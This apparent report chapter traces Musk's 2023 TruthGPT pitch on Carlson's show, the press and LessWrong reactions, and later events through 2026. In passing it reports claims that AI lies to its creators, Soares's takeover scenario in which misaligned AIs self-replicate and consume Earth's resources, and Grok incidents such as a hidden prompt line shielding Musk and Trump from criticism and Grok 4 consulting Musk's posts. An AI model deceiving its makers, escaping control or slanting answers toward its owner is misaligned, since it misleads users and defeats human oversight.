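The idea reassured some people. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people in AI safety debate, describes the writer's friend, a Musk fan who thought extinction was no longer a problem because xAI would win the race and release a maximally curious superintelligence. The writer answered that people mostly want the truth because it helps them get other things. The same is presumably true of an AI, since one that wanted to get rid of humanity would need accurate beliefs to do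 it.

### "Woke" AI and extinction

On LessWrong, people who agreed with Musk about extinction were puzzled that he kept bringing up political correctness. One commenter, who knew that Musk had talked with Yudkowsky more than once, was baffled that he gave "woke" chatbots any real weight next to human extinction. Another answered that Musk had tried several strategies, including regulation, OpenAI and the call for a moratorium, and had never said doom was certain. That reading seems fair, since someone who thinks catastrophe is merely possible can reasonably worry about other things too. But it's still odd to respond to a smaller worry in a way that makes the larger one worse.

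Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought Musk was half right. He told Zahn, who was reporting for ABC News, that unreliable and untruthful AI was a genuine safety risk, but that tying the question to political correctness might be a mistake. Anybody who wants to be credible about truth, he said, has to separate it from politics. (When Musk later called strict adherence to truth the only way to build safe AI, Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, hoped that he would someday hold himself to that standard.)

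Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, was harsher: "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'" Musk had endorsed Republican candidates the year before, so the suspicion had some basis, but it concerned his motives, not whether ChatGPT was biased. Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University traced the complaint to the view that most of the model's training text leans left. Her colleague Ruslan Salakhutdinov said that a product with millions of users needs safeguards, and that what counts as fair or neutral depends partly on its designers' judgement. Yudkowsky similarly said that to get an AI to draw a line in a sensible place, its makers would have to know where that was, and that politics "doesn't draw lines that finely".

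These last remarks are a particular problem for TruthGPT, because a request for a poem praising Trump has no true answer. Somebody at Musk's company would still have to decide how the chatbot should respond.

People who reject warnings of extinction had the opposite complaint from the LessWrong commenters. In October 2023, *AI Risks*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, dismissed warnings about hypothetical existential risks as hype and "a misguided bet with our future". It names Musk and connects the warnings to longtermism, a philosophy that puts great weight on the far future. Dogmatic longtermists, it argues, would sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied catastrophe such as "AI enslavement". That may be true of some of them. But Musk, speaking to Carlson, asked for a regulator like the one for aviation, which hardly requires sacrificing anyone, and people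 who expect dangerous AI within decades can worry about it for their own sake.

### What the press picked up

Most reporters led with Musk's planned product, TruthGPT. *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*, the Reuters story, opened by presenting it as a challenge to ChatGPT. The Associated Press report in Fortune mentioned the danger to humanity and ChatGPT's alleged liberal bias together in its opening sentence. The Washington Times presented TruthGPT as an answer to that bias, and added that Musk had already incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada in early March. This focus is understandable, since Musk had been warning about AI for years and a new company was news, but it meant that many readers encountered the safety argument as a kind of product description.

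PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity* was sarcastic but fairer than most of the mockery. Its writer, Dave James, saw some value in a rival to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had moved from its non-profit beginnings towards profit, but he doubted that Musk would be any less biased. A Fox banner during the interview read "Elon Musk: Left-wing programmers train AI to lie", and James joked that Musk would presumably need right-wing programmers to tell the truth. He also noted that Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter without, as far as anyone knew, buying a large number of AI chips.

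The San Francisco news site SFist was hostile. Its writer accused Musk of mixing up a culture war with the AI race, wondered whether the "truth" would be Trump's, Putin's or just Musk's, and called his argument about interesting humans poor philosophy. But the piece also reported Musk's call for a regulator and linked it to a column by Ezra Klein of the New York Times, who had said that many people in AI wanted regulation. Salon (2023) ridiculed Musk and Carlson and gave more prominence to Musk's claim that birth control and abortion could end humanity than to anything about AI.

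Hardly anyone examined what Carlson had claimed. James picked out his remark on "Fox & Friends" that people who take themselves too seriously, "like Stalin… or Chuck Schumer", should make everyone uncomfortable. *Elon Musk to launch truth-seeking artificial intelligence platform TruthGPT*, on the financial site Investing.com, is unusual in quoting Carlson's warning about dishonest AI. It correctly attributes the warning to him, but it also attributes to Musk the claim that "left-wing experts" programmed ChatGPT, which sounds more like Fox's banner than like Musk's other quoted remarks. No AI-safety writer seems to have replied to Carlson's warning, although it was a better point than the one about chimpanzees.

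### Whether conservative attention would help

When AI-safety advocates argued in 2023 about whether to court conservative television, they argued about Glenn Beck rather than Carlson. The LessWrong post *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck*, from mid-2023, urged Yudkowsky to appear on Beck's show. Beck had just made two hour-long segments on AI, and had said that it would cure cancer "right before we kill all humans on planet Earth". The writer called him the only popular mainstream host who took AI safety seriously. Carlson had presented the subject to a far larger audience only months before, but his two nights with Musk had apparently not made him look like an ally.

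Several commenters thought the idea was dangerous. One feared that AI safety would become "red-tribe-coded", meaning a Republican cause, and that people would then stop thinking clearly about it. Another argued that no cause can win over both parties, and that AI safety needs the left because it requires the government to act against a powerful industry. Others cited China and Ukraine as issues on which voters of both parties had broadly agreed. Another commenter argued that appearing only on neutral shows, and never on conservative ones, is itself likely to polarise an issue.

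I think this last argument is the strongest, because conservatives were going to hear about AI anyway, and if safety researchers stayed away, they would hear about it from somebody else. Beck said that people like Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had turned him down for political reasons. A commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, another LessWrong post, made the same point about mass movements, arguing that they are dumb and hard to aim, but that one against AI might arise whether or not the experts wanted it and would probably be stupider without them. When asked again in July 2025, the commenter who had worried about a "red-tribe" label said that going on the show was a great idea and that the earlier view had probably been wrong.

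Polls suggested that many Republicans already saw AI as a danger. Odd anon, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited an Ipsos poll in which 70 per cent of Trump voters and 60 per cent of Biden voters agreed that AI might put humanity's future at risk. In another poll, 31 per cent of Republicans and 21 per cent of Democrats were very worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Odd anon concluded that if the issue ever split the parties, the right would probably favour safety more.

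But people who fear AI do not necessarily want a federal agency to deal with it. In a Monmouth University poll that Zvi had discussed in March, 70 per cent of Democrats favoured an agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, against only 36 per cent of Republicans. Musk asked for almost exactly this kind of agency on Carlson's programme, whose viewers were probably the hardest to convince.

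## After Fox: Carlson's later statements and Musk's company, 2023 to 2026

Fox dismissed Carlson on Monday 24 April 2023 without giving a reason. Six days earlier, on the day part two of the Musk interview aired, the network had settled a defamation suit by the voting-machine company Dominion over false claims about the 2020 election, for $787 million according to Status, a media newsletter. *Tucker Carlson finally breaks his silence after being fired by Fox* (Bauder, 2023) collects newspaper reports based on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that Carlson's "highly offensive and crude" private messages, which had come to light in the lawsuit, were a catalyst for the decision. The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post reported that one message contained a slur against a senior Fox executive.

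Nobody seems to have produced evidence that the AI segments contributed to Carlson's dismissal. The timing is weak evidence, since he was on air every weeknight and any dismissal would have come within days of some contentious broadcast. He said in *All-In Podcast E155*, from late 2023, that Fox had never told him why he was dismissed, and he compared the affair to an Agatha Christie story with many suspects.

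He went on to host "The Tucker Carlson Show", a video podcast on which he follows "his every whim", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One episode, about biblical giants, had 1.5 million views on YouTube.

### Carlson's later warnings

Carlson's most extreme statement about AI came in April 2024, on Joe Rogan's podcast. Rogan compared humanity to a caterpillar that builds a cocoon without knowing why, and expected digital life to emerge and essentially become a god. Carlson replied that something people made could not be a god, though he thought people would worship it. He thought it would probably "get away from us" and control us. According to All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns*, he said that if AI was bad for people, they should "strangle it in its crib" immediately. He also asked why nobody just blew up the data centres.

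A year earlier Carlson had left the remedy to Musk, who preferred cutting the power. By proposing to bomb data centres, Carlson went further than Musk, and in one respect further than Yudkowsky, who had reserved air strikes for data centres that broke an international ban. Carlson mentioned no ban and didn't say who should do the bombing. But his proposal was conditional. He was asking why people who really believed that AI would enslave or exterminate humanity were letting it happen, which was a fair question to put to Rogan. One answer is that companies would rebuild the data centres, or build them in other countries, so destroying a few would achieve little without an agreement to stop.

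In a podcast episode of 20 May, probably in 2025, Carlson told the former Navy SEAL Shawn Ryan that AI was "already at this point beyond human control". According to Sportskeeda, he said people in the industry had told him that it was lying to its creators, "which suggests consciousness". Ryan rightly disagreed about consciousness. A model can learn to mislead people if training rewards misleading answers, whether or not it feels anything. Carlson was also wrong about control, because companies could still withdraw or switch off their models, even if they understood them poorly.

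Carlson put the same questions to Sam Altman on 10 September 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Altman said ChatGPT was not alive and did nothing until somebody asked. When Carlson asked whether it lied, Altman distinguished lying from hallucinating. He said that if a user asked an early version what year President Tucker Carlson was born, the most likely continuation was a year, so the model guessed one instead of answering that there had been no such president. His example explains one kind of false answer that involves no intention to deceive. It doesn't cover models whose makers train them to withhold information, which Musk had complained about in 2023.

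Carlson asked better questions about morality. In 2023 he had said the Democratic Party controlled OpenAI "to some degree". Now he asked Altman who had decided what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong, and why the Gospel of John should count for more than the Marquis de Sade. Altman pointed to the "model spec", OpenAI's public rules for the model's behaviour, and said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers. He wouldn't name the staff who wrote the rules, but said, "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me".

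Altman wanted ChatGPT to reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. Carlson asked whether he would then accept an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Altman answered that users should be free to hold that opinion and that the AI shouldn't call them immoral for it. That is a sensible rule for dealing with users, but it doesn't answer Carlson's question about the AI's own default. If the average view opposed gay marriage, OpenAI would have to either adopt it or admit that someone at the company was choosing the AI's moral views.

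Carlson also suggested that Altman was on course to have more power than any other living person. Altman said he used to worry about that, but now thought billions of people would become more capable together by using the technology. Carlson had earlier talked about blowing things up, but his main concern here was unaccountable moral authority, and he pressed for the names of the people responsible.

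On a later All-In episode, Carlson stressed what governments could do with AI. He expected AI to eliminate jobs on a large scale and governments to use it to repress the people who had lost them, and he called this "the obvious next 10 years". Rude Vulture's *Tucker Carlson Warns AI Will Eliminate Jobs* gives no date for the remarks, but they seem to come from an appearance around December 2025, not the one in late 2023. Carlson wanted ordinary citizens to be protected from surveillance, and he complained that nobody had explained "why we should be excited about this". He also distrusted the word "safety", which he said social media companies had already used as an excuse to suppress opinions.

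This is the closest he has come to his "deeper problem" of April 2023, that whoever controls AI will control what people believe. It is hard to reconcile with what he told Rogan, because a government able to find and destroy every dangerous data centre would need to know a great deal about who was computing what, and Carlson doesn't trust governments with that knowledge. Limiting what inspectors may look at, for example by letting them count chips but not read messages, would reduce the conflict.

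In 2026 Carlson debated the investor Kevin O'Leary about data centres, energy and jobs, subjects closer to his old complaint about driverless trucks than to the Musk interview. On 11 September 2026 he published an interview with Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Russian state broadcaster RT covered it in three Spanish-language articles. In RT en Español's *¿Cuán poderosa es la oligarquía tecnológica de la IA?* (2026), Carlson says that AI companies are more powerful than the government, and Soares agrees up to a point, because people don't really understand what the companies are doing.

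Soares gave the example of hacking, estimating that in January 2026 only Israel's Mossad and America's National Security Agency could break into almost anything without the victim clicking on a link, and that by March Anthropic's Claude Mythos could too. He admitted that he had no security clearance and was guessing. His count of two looks low, since the Israeli company NSO Group had for years sold phone spyware that needed no click. But if a private company's model had gained this ability, that would still support Carlson's point about power, even if more than two organizations already had it.

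Soares thought the most likely result of building superintelligence was the destruction of the planet. RT en Español's *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026) gives his reasoning. The AIs would have aims slightly different from what anyone had asked for. They would run automated factories that built robots and more data centres, until the system could sustain and copy itself without people. It would then use up the Earth's resources, and might heat the surface to hundreds of degrees, because a hotter planet sheds heat faster and so allows more computing.

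Soares compared predicting this to predicting a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where the winner is easy to name but the moves are not. The comparison explains how someone could be sure of the outcome without knowing the details, which Musk had not explained. But it assumes that the AI is working against us, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim about the AI's aims. The year before, Soares had put the chance of extinction on the current path at 95 per cent or more, according to RT en Español's *Experto explica a Tucker Carlson por qué hay tanto empeño* (2026). He told Carlson that the companies continue because they hope to fit a thousand years of technological progress into two years, starting with a cure for cancer.

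Carlson's quoted remarks in the three articles are about the companies' power, while the warnings of extinction all come from Soares. Similarly, when Carlson spoke with Musk, he talked mostly about the companies' power, and Musk gave most of the warnings of extinction.

### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk never released a product called TruthGPT. In July 2023 he presented xAI as the company that would carry out the plan, and it released its chatbot, Grok, that November. xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk still describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking".

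xAI's staff steer Grok, a large language model, partly through a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In February 2025, users found that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorised change, and started publishing its system prompts.

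In July 2025, days after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that faulty instructions had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. The incident is weak evidence for the Waluigi effect, since xAI had just loosened Grok's rules. The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and abortion. Oren Etzioni's joke that by "truth" Musk means "agrees with me" now fairly described how Grok 4 handled some questions.

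Grok's answers don't always match Musk's views, though. In June 2025 its answer to one user was that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence in recent years. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it. It counts in Grok's favour that it can publicly contradict its owner, but Musk's reply is a reason to doubt his plan for a truth-seeking AI. If an owner corrects such a system whenever he dislikes its answers, they will reflect his own judgment of what is true.

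In early 2026, users had Grok produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children, until regulators in several countries opened investigations and xAI restricted the feature. The scandal was a serious safety failure, but it has little bearing on Grok's truthfulness.

Grok has done badly on Musk's smaller promise, a chatbot free of political steering. Some of the best-documented examples of what Carlson had warned of on "Fox & Friends" come from Grok, which his guest's company made. Musk's larger claim, that an AI curious about the universe would keep people alive, remains untested, because Grok is not a superintelligence and nobody knows how to check whether curiosity is its basic aim.

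### Conservatives and AI risk after 2023

No source traces later conservative opinion about AI to Carlson's two broadcasts, and it had plenty of other causes. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, was one of the people who tried to influence it directly. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence was a false god that would ruin everything the attendees valued. He put the chance of it causing extinction at well over half. But he had found that many people are unmoved by the risk of extinction, so he spent most of the talk on education, work, marriage and religion.

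Miller compared AIs to immigrants who would take every job and never assimilate. He also asked whose values AI tutors would teach children, a worry close to Carlson's. He wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and wanted people to treat its developers as "traitors to our nation". Later that day he confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. According to The Verge's report, which *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* reproduces in part, Miller said the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

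Miller (2025) acknowledges in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* that the talk caused "a fair amount of controversy" on LessWrong, including an argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. One critic doubted that people who wanted to protect American jobs and Christian values would ever support technical safety research. That may be right, but those people could still support a halt, which is what Miller asked for.

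Another reader thought it was manipulative of Miller to speak as if he shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, was now agnostic, and had no objection to modest genetic selection, which seems to support the complaint. He also narrowed his claim that people who know more about AI think doom is more likely, limiting it to people who know about AI safety. Even the narrower claim is weak evidence, since people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety.

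A year later the right was publicly split over AI. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 9 September 2026, minutes before Trump spoke elsewhere in Dallas, Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's programme "War Room" told a hard-right audience that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". Trump was telling Americans not to "kill the golden goose", while Bannon was on the same side as the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, an alliance described in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (Roytburg, 2026). The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* interviewed Soares respectfully about extinction.

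*The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres had also spread among rural residents of Republican states. Somebody who objects to a huge building near their home may have no opinion about superintelligence, so these people can't all be counted as converts to Soares's view.

As data centres became an issue in the midterm elections, Carlson's old network was trying to calm conservative anger over AI. Tesfaye (2026), in *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, names four hosts who pushed back against it. One was Laura Ingraham, who in 2023 had warned that ChatGPT was becoming a tool of the Left. Another was Will Cain, whose show discussed whether the industry's warnings were "simply a coordinated effort to consolidate control" (Fox News Radio, *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?*, 2026). Brian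 Kilmeade asked whether proposed guardrails were real safety measures or a Democratic campaign tactic (Caterina, *AI Hysteria Causing A National Overreaction*, 2026). Carlson had been similarly suspicious of "safety" on All-In, but he drew the opposite conclusion about AI itself.

Republican and Democratic voters are about equally worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But a little over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with just over a third of Democrats. In the Monmouth poll of early 2023, Democrats were much more supportive than Republicans of a federal AI agency. The two questions differ, but the most likely reason for the reversal is that Biden was president in 2023 and Trump in 2025.
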